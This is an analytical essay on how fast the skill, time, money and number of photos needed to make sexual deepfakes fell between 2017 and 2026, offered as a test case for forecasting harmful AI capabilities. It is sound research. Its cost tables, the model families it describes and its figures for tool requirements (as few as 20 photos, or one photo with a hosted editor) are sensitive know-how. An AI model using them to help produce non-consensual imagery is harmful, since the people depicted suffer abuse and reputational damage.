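# How fast the skill needed for a harmful AI capability falls: sexual deepfakes from 2017 to 2026 as a forecasting test

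## The case and the technology behind it

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveys the law of England and Wales and of the United States, and limits the term to imagery of identifiable adults. The term therefore excludes pictures of people who do not exist, and separate laws cover sexual imagery of anyone under eighteen. Some NCII consists of real photographs, such as those a former partner leaks. The rest is synthetic, and a sexual deepfake is synthetic NCII made with machine learning.

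The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, define a deepfake as "believable media generated by a deep neural network", so its success depends on whether viewers believe it. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, found definitions in 659 papers, about 95% of which treated deception as a purpose.

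Sexual deepfakes fit that picture awkwardly. The early ones were often unconvincing, yet they still did great harm to the women in them, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, point out. A fake can injure someone as soon as viewers recognise her, well before it is good enough to fool them. Anyone who asks how easy such a thing is to make must first set a quality bar, meaning how good the output has to be to count. (Many activists avoid the common phrase "deepfake pornography", Ding and colleagues add, because "pornography" wrongly implies consent.)

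Between 2017 and 2026, many more people became able to make a sexual deepfake. At the start, it took thousands of pictures of the person, powerful hardware and a good deal of patience, according to 404 Media's 2024 article *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*. By 2026, one photograph and a few minutes could be enough. This was a fall in the skill threshold, which is the least skill a person needs to reach a stated quality with a stated chance of success, on a stated budget of time and money. An unskilled actor, the lowest level on the scale, has ordinary computer literacy and no training in programming or image editing.

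At least one legislature has written a similar idea into law. Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification services, as quoted by Mai and colleagues, exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" by the user. The ban therefore targets products that make such skill unnecessary.

### From a Reddit account to a social network

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos made by using deep learning to swap celebrities' faces into pornography. Liu and colleagues date the word to November of that year, when a Reddit forum of the same name also opened. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, tracked the man down and published the first in-depth article in December.

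The first packaged program was FakeApp, a desktop program that ran the face-swapping algorithm for its user. Packaging means turning expert work into a product that a non-expert can operate. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates FakeApp to early January 2018, while the Motherboard reporter's own account, in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, dates it to the middle of that month. On either date, the program appeared only about two months after the word "deepfake". Reddit banned the forum in February, by which time it had more than 90,000 subscribers.

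DeepNude, released in 2019, was a $50 program that needed a single photograph, and its makers soon withdrew it, as the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reported. Open-weight image models arrived in 2022. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot take it back or monitor how people use it. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, the chatbot it had built into the social network X, and within weeks users were making sexualised pictures of real people in public threads.

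### Four families of software

Research on image generation grew rapidly after 2014. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces it from autoencoders and adversarial networks to the diffusion models behind many current systems. Four families of software matter for the history of sexual deepfakes. For a forecaster, the main difference between them is how much work each left to its user.

**Face-swapping networks trained on one pair of people.** The Reddit user's method used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the original system used this to swap faces. The system had one encoder, *E*, for both people and a separate decoder for each. In training, the encoder learned features common to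 both faces, while each decoder learned to rebuild only one person's face. If *x* is a picture of the second person and *D*₁ is the first person's decoder, then *D*₁(*E*(*x*)) shows the first person's face with the second person's pose, expression and lighting.

With this design, a network trained on one pair of people was useless for the next pair, so every new target required its own collection of pictures and its own training run. FakeApp removed the programming, but users still had to collect the pictures and train the network. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, an early legal study of the technology, describe a New York Times reporter who followed the program's instructions to put his own face on an actor's body. He supplied 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor, and the result was "semi-realistic". To get a realistic one, he enlisted someone with experience of blending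 faces into footage. The need for pictures helps explain why early targets were nearly all celebrities, since few private people had thousands of photographs of themselves online.

**Image-to-image networks** are a type of generative adversarial network, a class that dates from 2014. One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both until the generator's images are hard to tell from real ones. In the image-to-image version, the generator starts from a given picture and produces a matching picture of another kind, and the discriminator checks whether the two belong together. Mirsky and Lee describe two standard image-to-image frameworks: pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs of pictures, and CycleGAN, which can learn without matched pairs.

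Users no longer had to train a network themselves. A developer trained it once, and it then worked on photographs of people who were not in its training data. DeepNude used pix2pix, which was open-source, according to *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Customers paid for the app and supplied one picture. Such a network could perform only the conversion shown in its training examples, so DeepNude, which was trained only on images of women, could not produce images of men. Researchers later built face-swapping networks that also accepted new faces without fresh training for each pair.

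**Diffusion models with fine-tuning.** Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures in many small steps until only noise remains, and training a network to undo those steps. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture, and a written description can steer what the picture contains. Because these models are trained on vast numbers of captioned images, they can depict people in general in almost any setting, but they cannot reliably reproduce the appearance of a particular private person.

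Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, fills that gap. Its least demanding form adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which the user can save as a separate file. Mai and colleagues note that making such a file takes only a few images and consumer hardware, and that people can share it separately from the model it modifies. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) report in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that as few as 20 photographs are enough to depict a specific person. The user still had to install software, run it on a suitable computer and learn to get usable results. But one competent person could now make a file that any number of others could reuse, whereas in the first family every maker had to start again with each new pair.

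**Hosted general-purpose editors.** The model runs on a company's servers, and the user sends it a picture and a request in ordinary language. This requires no installation, no training and no computer able to run the model. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery on X*, divide the older process into four steps: obtaining a capable tool, finding pictures of the target, generating the image in private, and distributing it somewhere else. They argue that on X all four steps happened in one public post, because the tool, the pictures and the audience were already in the same place.

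The owner of a hosted editor can refuse requests, block outputs and see who asks for what, and can tighten or relax these controls overnight. The earlier families lacked this kind of barrier. Users of a hosted editor need permission, or a way around a refusal, more than they need skill. The skill threshold for a hosted editor can therefore rise again, which it can hardly do for a program already on thousands of home computers.

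The fall in skill only partly matches the succession of model families, because packaging improved on a separate schedule. FakeApp made the first family easier to use without any advance in the underlying networks. Commercial nudification websites let users upload a photograph to a model but seldom disclose which model it is, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection between the sites and the models. An outsider can see that a service needs only one photograph, and therefore little skill, without knowing which technical advance made that possible.

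### Why this case, and how it can mislead

Few harmful uses of AI give forecasters as long a record as sexual deepfakes, or one with as clear a beginning. Journalists were writing about them within weeks of the first posts, when only a handful of hobbyists were making them. In its 2019 report *Mapping the deepfake landscape*, Deeptrace, a firm that sold detection technology, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the number seven months earlier. Mirsky and Lee counted 3 academic papers on deepfakes in 2017 and more than 250 over the next three years, and Liu and colleagues later selected 826 peer-reviewed papers from 17,200 search results. Most of this literature concerns threats and detection, and a count of videos is little evidence of how skilled their makers were. But the record does establish dates and show what informed people thought at the time.

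The case also covers nearly the whole scale, from specialists to the general public, in under a decade. Evidence for the general-public end comes from Cui and colleagues, who collected 24,105 synthetic items from an anonymous message board over six weeks in early 2026. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The comparison somewhat overstates the trend, because the largest site in the earlier research, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities as targets. The researchers also found that a small core of active producers filled other people's requests, so a wider range of victims does not necessarily mean an equally wide range of producers. The 55.8% figure is still strong evidence that the technology had reached ordinary life.

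The problem with this case is that anyone who picks it in 2026 already knows how it ended. Suppose that in 2017 experts had worried about ten harmful capabilities, and that by 2026 two of them had come within an amateur's reach. A careful study of one of those two would show how fast the skill needed for it fell, but would provide no information about the other eight. A forecaster who took that speed as typical would greatly overestimate how many capabilities amateurs will gain and how soon.

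Sexual deepfakes may have been an especially easy case. Chesney and Citron argued that dangerous technologies tend to spread unless they depend on scarce inputs, and that scarcity limits their spread most when the input is tangible and hard to get, like plutonium. Deepfakes depended on knowledge, much of which academics and companies were keen to publish. A person making a picture can also judge the result by looking at it and easily try again, while someone attempting a laboratory procedure often has neither advantage. In July 2019 Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2019) treated DeepNude as an illustration of a wider problem with powerful AI systems, arguing that such things are fairly easy to build once pre-trained networks are available. That argument applies only to fields where the hard parts are already public and reusable.

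Hindsight also shapes the choice of dates. The fall in required skill took about a year and a half if measured from the Reddit account to the first one-photo program, but eight years if measured to image editing inside a social network. It looks slower still if measured from the first adversarial networks in 2014. Counting earlier face-swapping systems, which fitted a three-dimensional model to a photograph and could require a person to mark facial landmarks and hairlines by hand, would push the start back further.

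The case is still useful, but these limitations restrict what a test on it can prove. A forecasting method has a serious weakness if it misses this fall in required skill even when given everything public at the time. But a method might predict the fall correctly only because it predicts that everything becomes easy, and a single case in which the required skill did fall can't reveal that method's false alarms.

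The questions for a forecaster are how fast the skill needed to make a sexual deepfake fell between late 2017 and the end of 2025, whether anyone could have foreseen that speed from what was known beforehand, and whether the answer helps with other harmful capabilities such as fraud, hacking and the misuse of biology. The answer to the first question depends on how its terms are defined. *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018), a Bloomberg explainer in Fortune, said that the technology had once belonged to researchers "but now anyone could use it". A year later, experts told Fortune (2019) that a high-quality deepfake still took skill and experience. Both claims were right, because the first was about running a program and the second was about making a good deepfake.

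## Defining the threshold so that it can be measured

The skill threshold is a function of four variables. Write *q* for the quality bar, *p* for the required chance of success, *B* for the budget and *t* for the date. Then

*S*(*q*, *p*, *B*, *t*) = the smallest skill *s* at which Pr(the result reaches *q*, given *s*, *B* and *t*) ≥ *p*.

A stricter *q* or a higher *p* can raise *S* but never lower it, whereas a larger budget can only lower it or leave it unchanged. *S* does not necessarily fall over time, because the owner of a hosted editor can start refusing requests. The formula ranks skill levels without measuring the distance between them. A programmer ranks above someone with ordinary computer literacy, but not by any number of units, so skill cannot have a halving time as hours, dollars and numbers of pictures can. A forecaster can only date when *S* drops to the level of an unskilled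 actor.

Suppose an unskilled person has one photograph of someone else, an hour and $50. If the result only has to be recognisable as the person in the photograph, they could make it in 2019, when DeepNude went on sale. If most viewers must also take it for a real photograph, 2019 is much too early. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that a single photograph can be enough to meet that standard, though only for ordinary portraits. Changing the required quality, *q*, alone moves the date by about six years.

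### What goes into the budget

The budget *B* has several parts, each of which leaves different evidence. Expertise belongs to *s*, not *B*, but a forecaster has to observe it too.

| Input | What to count | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Minutes of the person's attention, including finding and learning the tool | Timed sessions, screen recordings |
| Waiting time | Minutes in which a machine or service runs unattended | Program logs, published running times |
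| Money | Payments needed for this attempt | Archived price pages, receipts |
| Hardware | The class of machine the person must own or rent | Stated minimum requirements, rental prices |
| Pictures of the target | How many, and whether ordinary snapshots will do | Dated instructions, tests on consenting volunteers |
| Expertise | What the person must already know | Trials with people whose training is on record |

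Working time and waiting time need separate entries because a network that trains overnight may take only ten minutes of anyone's attention. Whether it meets a limit of "under an hour" depends on which of the two the limit covers. One input can also replace another. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that makers on that site often used free cloud access instead of buying a machine with the powerful processors they needed.

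The number of pictures needed depends heavily on the quality required. When Han and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, the site's guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 facial images of one person for a realistic video. Programs that needed only a single photograph had already existed for four years, but their output was different and usually cruder.

Expertise is the hardest input to observe because people who write instructions tend to leave out what they already know. A journalist's attempt is useful evidence about time and cost, but one person's result isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

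### Making and commissioning

Making a sexual deepfake and commissioning one need separate thresholds, because writing a request takes no technical skill. Han and colleagues counted 830 paid requests on MrDeepFakes by November 2023. About 95% of them got a reply, with a median wait of 16 hours. A shared threshold would have dropped to the bottom of the scale when the first maker took an order, and no later improvement in software could have moved it.

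Commissioning therefore needs a separate threshold, based mostly on money, waiting time and whether a seller will accept the job. Commissioning also depends on a small number of skilled people. About 10 to 15 sellers answered a disproportionate share of the requests that Han and colleagues studied, and one of them had replied to 531. Those sellers can fill only a limited number of orders, whereas any number of people can run a downloadable program at once.

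Human labour is a better dividing line between commissioning an image and making one than a spending limit. Sellers asked $87.50 on average, but the cheapest offer was $1 for a short video within half an hour, so a low price does not rule out a commission. The buyer has commissioned the image if another person works on the order. If software carries out the request, the user has made the image, even if they only typed a sentence to a hosted service.

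### An experiment with novices

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) tested how easy deepfakes are to make by giving people the task and a time limit. They knew of no earlier study that had done so, and most claims about the ease of making deepfakes rest on impressions. They recruited students through a university mailing list and sorted them into four groups by training: introductory computing only, several computing courses, machine learning, and visual effects.

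Participants had two hours to make a non-sexual video in which a member of the research team appeared to speak a set sentence in his own voice. They received three videos of him, each about an hour long, and a six-second clip of someone else saying the sentence. Anyone stuck for more than ten minutes could ask a researcher for help, who gave directions but did not solve the problem. Participants earned $35 for the first of two sessions and $45 for the second, plus $10 in each session if they completed a deepfake.

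In the first session, participants chose their own tools. Nine of the 39 (23.1%) made a complete deepfake with picture and sound, ten managed only one of the two, and twenty managed neither. The team then invited the same people back and gave them a program for the voice, another for the video, and tutorials for both. Of the 29 who returned, 17 (58.6%) succeeded.

Success meant only that a participant had produced both parts with deepfake tools and combined them. Five examiners, who knew that the videos might be fake, then judged them. With the sound on, they judged every video fake.

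Thirty-nine people is a small sample. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a 95% interval around a proportion *r* observed in *n* people, is

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *r* = 9/39, the midpoint is 0.255 and the half-width is 0.128, so the interval runs from about 13% to 38%. For the session with set tools, it runs from 41% to 74%. If success requires fooling the examiners, the first session has zero successes instead of nine, and the same formula gives an upper limit of about 9%.

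The forecast date also depends on the choice of *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success start at nine successes to thirty failures and double every year. The success rate would reach 50% after 1.7 years and 90% after 4.9 years, so a forecaster who requires 90% reliability instead of 50% would give a date more than three years later.

These intervals account only for chance in who took part, and the experiment had biases in both directions. Every participant had taken at least one course in computing or visual effects, so even the lowest group ranked above an unskilled actor. They also had help on call and close to ideal material, with hours of footage of a man facing the camera. On the other hand, many said they would have finished with more time, and copying a voice as well as a face is harder than making a still picture. With the audio muted, the examiners found the videos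 from the second session realistic and free of distortion, so the same students would probably have done better with a silent picture.

Naming the right programs and supplying tutorials probably accounts for much of the rise from 23.1% to 58.6%, and neither required an advance in the underlying networks. Practice and dropout may also have contributed, since the second session was everyone's second try and people who had struggled may have been less likely to return. Even if all ten missing participants had returned and failed, 17 of 39 (44%) would have succeeded.

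Mehta and colleagues published in April 2023, but their tutorials dated from 2021, and the tools have changed a lot since. Their participants struggled mainly to find a suitable program and get it to run. In the first session they called for help 28 times, and half of those calls were about debugging. An image editor built into a social network removes both obstacles. Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised images of real people among Grok's public replies between 19 February and 27 March 2026. But they analysed only conversations in which Grok returned an image, so we cannot tell from their data how often a beginner's request fails.

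### How good the result has to be

Legislators have faced the same choice of quality bar. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, sorts American state laws on synthetic NCII by how they define the offence: by the word "deepfake", how the image was made, what it shows, or how realistic it is. Delaware's law names generative adversarial networks, and covers the diffusion models that came later only through the words "or other digital technology". Mohlin prefers definitions based on what the image shows. A forecaster has a similar reason to judge the output, since a bar tied to one technique becomes useless when makers switch to another.

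Realism can be measured by how well people tell synthetic images from photographs. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) defines images as more realistic when viewers do worse at this task. This avoids relying on opinions about whether a picture "looks realistic".

Kramer and colleagues used this kind of test on pictures of real people. They gave a commercial chatbot one photograph of each of 100 celebrities and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. Then they showed 115 people a mixture of real and synthetic portraits, one at a time. By their estimate, viewers took 68% of the synthetic portraits for photographs, compared with 70% of the real ones. Viewers who knew a celebrity's face well were no better at spotting the fakes.

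When the researchers showed each portrait between two other pictures of the celebrity, both labelled as real photographs, a new group of 127 viewers identified 56% of the synthetic portraits. The synthetic portraits had fooled most viewers in the other test but narrowly failed this one. A quality threshold therefore has to specify what viewers can see besides the image.

The study is still weak evidence about sexual deepfakes of private people. The portraits showed only the head and neck, at a modest size. The researchers adjusted their colour, contrast and blur to match the real photographs, although they say this was not necessary for realism alone. The image model may also have learned the celebrities' faces from its training data, which is much less likely for a private person.

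Other experiments give very different figures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits generated in July 2025 and found that they answered correctly 85.2% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses their data and reports that viewers caught 84.7% of the synthetic portraits, so only about 15% passed as real, far short of "most viewers".

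Better technology probably doesn't explain the gap. In another experiment, Kramer and colleagues used the same chatbot to create faces of people who do not exist, and viewers recognized 20% of them as synthetic. Kim and Kim's viewers recognized 80% of the faces from a version of that chatbot, and both teams took their real photographs from the same public collection. The image model behind the chatbot may have differed, but the test designs also differed. Kramer and colleagues matched each synthetic face to a real photograph, whereas Kim and Kim gave their viewers practice rounds with the answers, and two-thirds of their images were synthetic. Kim and Kim's older viewers also did worse than younger ones, especially on phones.

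The choice of test images matters at least as much. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately used difficult images, and 165 users classified 54% correctly, barely better than guessing. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, did not select images to deceive, and in August 2024 their 12,500 players identified 63% of the synthetic images. But players did worse than chance on photographs in which software had replaced only one element. A sexual deepfake made by altering a photograph also keeps part of the original, so tests on wholly synthetic portraits may understate how convincing it can be.

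The result from Kamali and colleagues falls between these extremes. Their 50,444 participants correctly identified 76% of the synthetic images, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*. To get 450 test images, the researchers generated more than 3,000 and kept the roughly 15% that did not look artificial at first glance. Someone making a deepfake can select images in the same way. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of being good enough, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The quality of a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a patient person can achieve in an hour.

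### Whether realism is the right test

Many scholars think that the wrong of a sexual deepfake doesn't depend on its realism. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, draws on philosophers including Öhman and De Ruiter, for whom the central wrong is making and circulating sexual images of someone without her consent, even if every viewer knows the images are fake. If deception were the only harm, labelling an image as fake would remove it. Mahr's counterexample is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, the target of a fabricated sexual video in 2018. Few people believed the video was real, but it still set off a wave of sexual abuse and rape threats against her.

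McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) go further, arguing in a policy briefing that creating such an image already violates the woman's sexual autonomy and that many victims experience this as an assault. Mohlin similarly concludes that labelling an image as fake should not be a legal defence.

The objection is right about when harm begins, but realism can still make the harm worse. An employer who believes a fake may act on it, and a convincing image makes the victim's denial harder to accept. McGlynn and Toparlak themselves list reputational and economic damage among the risks. A forecaster therefore needs two thresholds, one for when fakes begin to cause harm and a higher one for when they become convincing. The lower one matters more for victims. In 2019, someone tracking only convincing fakes would have reported that the danger was still years away, even though women were already being harmed.

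The lower bar must apply only to images made with machine learning. People were pasting faces onto other bodies by hand long before deep learning, and those montages can be recognisable too. If recognisability were the only condition, the threshold might have been low all along. Restricting the bar this way brings technique back into the definition, which Mohlin would avoid in a criminal statute, but it is reasonable when the question is what AI made easier.

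### Two resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. The history of sexual deepfakes needs two.

The **low bar** is met when at least half of the unskilled people who try can make a sexual deepfake that most people who know the target recognise as that person.

The **high bar** is met if at least half of them can make one that most viewers take for real when they see it on its own, with no labelled photographs for comparison.

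Both criteria assume one photograph of the target, under an hour of working and waiting time combined, under $10 and no technical skill. The user may try again within those limits but may not commission anyone else. DeepNude cost $50, so it fails both criteria regardless of how little skill it took. Each criterion is dated to the first day it is met, even if the owner of a hosted service later blocks the requests.

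Researchers could not ethically test either criterion on people who had not agreed to it, so the evidence has to come from harmless substitutes, such as the task Mehta and colleagues set, and from the dated public record of what tools required. This evidence will usually give a range of dates, from the last date when an unskilled person would clearly have failed to the first date when one could clearly have succeeded.

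## Reconstructing the fall in time, money, computing and data

People who make sexual deepfakes seldom publish their hours and expenses. The best dated evidence comes from reporters and academics who made harmless videos, usually of themselves or of famous men, and wrote down what it took.

For the early years, these videos are a close substitute for sexual deepfakes, because a face-swapping program does much the same job whatever the rest of the footage shows. Robertson's *I'm using AI to face-swap Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos*, from February 2018, describes working with FakeApp, then the program best known for sexual deepfakes. Late in 2019 Timothy B. Lee, a reporter at Ars Technica, used one of the two free programs used to make most of the videos that Han and colleagues found on MrDeepFakes.

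After 2022 the substitute gets worse, because reporters switched to commercial services that create a talking likeness of the user. The service in Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023) blocked explicit material and required customers to record their consent. Easy self-portraits on such services show how little skill the technique takes, but someone who wanted a sexual deepfake would have had to find a supplier that allowed it. Self-portraits also understate the shortage of pictures, since people can always film themselves again. On the other hand, most of these attempts included a cloned voice, which a silent fake doesn't need.

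### Attempts at video

Robertson spent a couple of days with FakeApp. One training run took a few hours and another ran all night, which left time for only a few tries a day. By Robertson's own account, the attempts "basically failed". The steps were not complicated, but they required judgement that Robertson lacked. It was hard to tell whether poor results came from unsuitable pictures or mistakes in technique, or to know when more training would stop helping.

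A few weeks later, a New York Times reporter had more success putting his own face on an actor's body. His attempt, described in *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018), took three days and $85.96 in rented computing, and an expert helped him with the final version. Poynter, an American journalism institute, tried to make a deepfake in June 2018 and failed. A year later, Poynter (2019) still thought that deepfakes were hard to make and that extracting enough pictures alone took several days.

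Lee's attempt is the best documented of the early ones. The Daily Dot (2019) reported that he spent two weeks putting the face of Data, the android from Star Trek, on Mark Zuckerberg. After discarding the poor pictures, he had 2,598 of one face and 2,224 of the other. He rented a machine with four data-centre graphics cards, the processors that do most of the computation in training a neural network, and ran it for a week at a cost of $552. The Daily Dot called the video "far from convincing".

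In February 2023, Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11, according to WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* (2023). He gave hosted services one photograph and a short recording of his voice, and got back a video of himself delivering a lecture he had never given. Mollick wrote in *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself* that he hoped the video was still obviously fake. WHYY described the delivery as stiff but said that people who did not know him well would probably not question it.

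Later attempts were similar. Axios' reporter supplied two minutes of footage and could then make a short clip in less than five minutes. The service charged $199 to set up the likeness and about $3 for each minute of video. In July 2024 *You can now create deepfake videos*, by the political scientist Kai Arzheimer, described making a deepfake on a free trial with just over two minutes of footage and about ten minutes of further work. In late 2025 The Iowa Source's *It's Easier Than Ever to Make Your Own Deepfakes* described a free phone app that needed only a brief recording of the writer reading out numbers and turning his head. The app then generated videos of him riding a horse and hitting a good tennis serve.

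| Date | Attempt | Time | Money | Material | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2018 | Robertson, face swaps | A couple of days | Not stated | Many pictures | Own PC | Failed |
| Mar 2018 | The New York Times, face swap with expert help | 3 days | $85.96 | 2,884 pictures of two people | Rented machine | Realistic after the expert's work |
| June 2018 | Poynter | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Failed |
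| Dec 2019 | Lee, in The Daily Dot, face swap | 2 weeks | $552 | 4,822 pictures of two people | Four rented data-centre cards | Complete but unconvincing |
| Feb 2023 | Mollick, talking portrait | 8 minutes | $11 | One photograph, a short voice recording | None beyond an ordinary computer | Passable to strangers |
| Aug 2023 | Axios, talking portrait | Under 5 minutes a clip, after set-up | $199, then about $3 a minute | 2 minutes of footage | None beyond an ordinary device | Convincing to friends and family |
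| By July 2024 | Arzheimer, talking portrait | About 12 minutes | Free trial | 2 minutes of footage | None beyond an ordinary device | Good, slightly robotic voice |
| Late 2025 | The Iowa Source, invented scenes | Not stated | Free | A brief recording | Phone | Complete videos |

The task changes between the 2019 and 2023 rows. Everyone up to Lee swapped a face into existing footage, whereas Mollick and the reporters after him had a service generate new footage of a person talking. Some products were also much faster than these attempts suggest. Four months before Lee finished, ITV's *Why is there increasing concern about deepfake videos?* (2019) described a Chinese phone app that turned its users into film stars or pop singers in seconds, from one photograph. But the app used its own stock of clips, so it could not have done what Lee wanted.

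### Still images

Still pictures need a separate series because their makers don't have to keep movement consistent across frames. The fullest early account comes from the security company FireEye, whose staff demonstrated the technique at a hacking conference in August 2020. In *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations*, Tully and Foster (2020) fine-tuned an open-source portrait generator on a few hundred pictures of the actor Tom Hanks. This took less than a day on one graphics card, and the model could then produce any number of new portraits of him. They wrote that such work cost tens of dollars, and ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact* (2020) put the cost at less than $100.

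Wired reported that the portraits had unnatural neck folds and skin at full size but could easily pass as real at the size of a profile picture. Whether they met the high bar therefore depended on how large they appeared on screen. They met the low bar more easily because the likeness was good, but professionals made them. Tully told Wired that people without much experience could do the same. He may have been right, but his own success doesn't show that.

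By the start of 2025 the published requirements were much lower. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put them at as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and one high-end gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The researchers did not test these figures because they decided on ethical grounds to generate no images. They relied on guidance, makers' descriptions of their own models and online tutorials, and the 15 minutes came from one video that advertised how quick the process was. Some of the most popular models had used around 200 pictures. The figures of 20 pictures and 15 minutes are therefore minimums that enthusiasts advertised, and a beginner's first attempt would probably have taken longer.

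| Date | Kind of still-image system | Pictures of the target | Machine time | User's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepNude, trained in advance for one conversion | 1 | Not stated | Home computer |
| Aug 2020 | Fine-tuned portrait generator, Tully and Foster | A few hundred | Less than a day | One graphics card |
| Start of 2025 | Fine-tuned general image model, Hawkins and colleagues | 20 to 200 | As little as 15 minutes | One high-end gaming card |
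| Late 2025 | Hosted general-purpose editor | 1 | Minutes at most | None beyond a phone |

The number of pictures needed rises before it falls, because DeepNude altered a photograph that already contained the person, while Tully and Foster's model had to learn a face well enough to draw it from scratch. A single curve through all four rows would measure the order in which different kinds of product appeared.

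The hardware column leaves out a lot of computing. According to Tully and Foster's slides, training the original portrait generator took nine days on eight data-centre cards, or 72 card-days. The whole research project behind it used the equivalent of 51 years on a single card. FireEye needed less than one additional card-day. A hosted editor moves the remaining computing off the user's machine, but a company still has to run it. The user's share of the computing fell to almost nothing, though the total may well have risen.

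### Calculating a halving time

If a cost falls at a steady rate from *C*₀ to *C*₁ over a period Δ*t*, its halving time is

*H* = Δ*t* · ln 2 / ln(*C*₀/*C*₁).

Here ln(*C*₀/*C*₁)/ln 2 is the number of halvings from *C*₀ to *C*₁, and *H* is the length of the period divided by that number.

Lee's two weeks come to 20,160 minutes, which is 2,520 times Mollick's eight. That is 11.3 halvings in the 38 months from December 2019 to February 2023, so the time needed halved about every 3.4 months. The fall is slower when measured from the New York Times attempt in March 2018, which took three days. Those 4,320 minutes are 540 times Mollick's eight, which is 9.1 halvings in 59 months, or one every 6.5 months.

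The same arithmetic works for money and pictures.

| Quantity | Start | End | Change | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, video | 3 days, Mar 2018 | 8 minutes, Feb 2023 | 540-fold fall | 6.5 months |
| Time, video | 2 weeks, Dec 2019 | 8 minutes, Feb 2023 | 2,520-fold fall | 3.4 months |
| Time, video | 3 days, Mar 2018 | 2 weeks, Dec 2019 | 4.7-fold rise | None (doubled every 9.6 months) |
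| Money, video | $85.96, Mar 2018 | $11, Feb 2023 | 7.8-fold fall | 20 months |
| Money, video | $552, Dec 2019 | $11, Feb 2023 | 50-fold fall | 6.7 months |
| Money, video | $85.96, Mar 2018 | $552, Dec 2019 | 6.4-fold rise | None (doubled every 8 months) |
| Machine time, stills | Under a day, Aug 2020 | 15 minutes, start of 2025 | Up to 96-fold fall | 8 months or longer |
| Pictures, stills | About 300, Aug 2020 | 20, start of 2025 | 15-fold fall | 14 months |

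(Tully and Foster wrote "a few hundred" pictures, and 300 is one reading of that. If the right figure for 2025 is the 200 that some popular models used, the halving time for pictures becomes more than seven years.)

The reported time and money needed to make a deepfake rose between March 2018 and December 2019, by factors of about five and six respectively, although nobody believes that deepfakes became harder to make in that period. If two careful reporters can differ that much in the opposite direction to the real trend, a similar difference could account for a good part of the fall measured from either report.

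The best-fitting line through all three timed attempts, with time on a logarithmic scale, gives a halving time of 5.9 months. But three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, and the usual 95% interval around the slope runs from a very steep fall to a very steep rise. The three attempts alone therefore don't show whether the time fell or rose. We can be confident that it fell because we know how the software changed and because several people have repeated something like Mollick's result.

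### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the fall came in one step. Mollick wrote that what he had done was impossible a few months earlier, and that all the tools he used had come out since then. If the time needed had halved steadily every 3.4 months, the job would have taken a little over eight hours by mid-2021 and under an hour by mid-2022, but there is no sign of either in the record. Makers who stayed with the older technique saw no such collapse. In late 2023, guides on MrDeepFakes still advised using 3,000 to 15,000 pictures, more than the New York Times reporter had used of himself five years before. Han and colleagues found that members of that forum praised one-picture programs for simple videos but complained about them for complicated ones.

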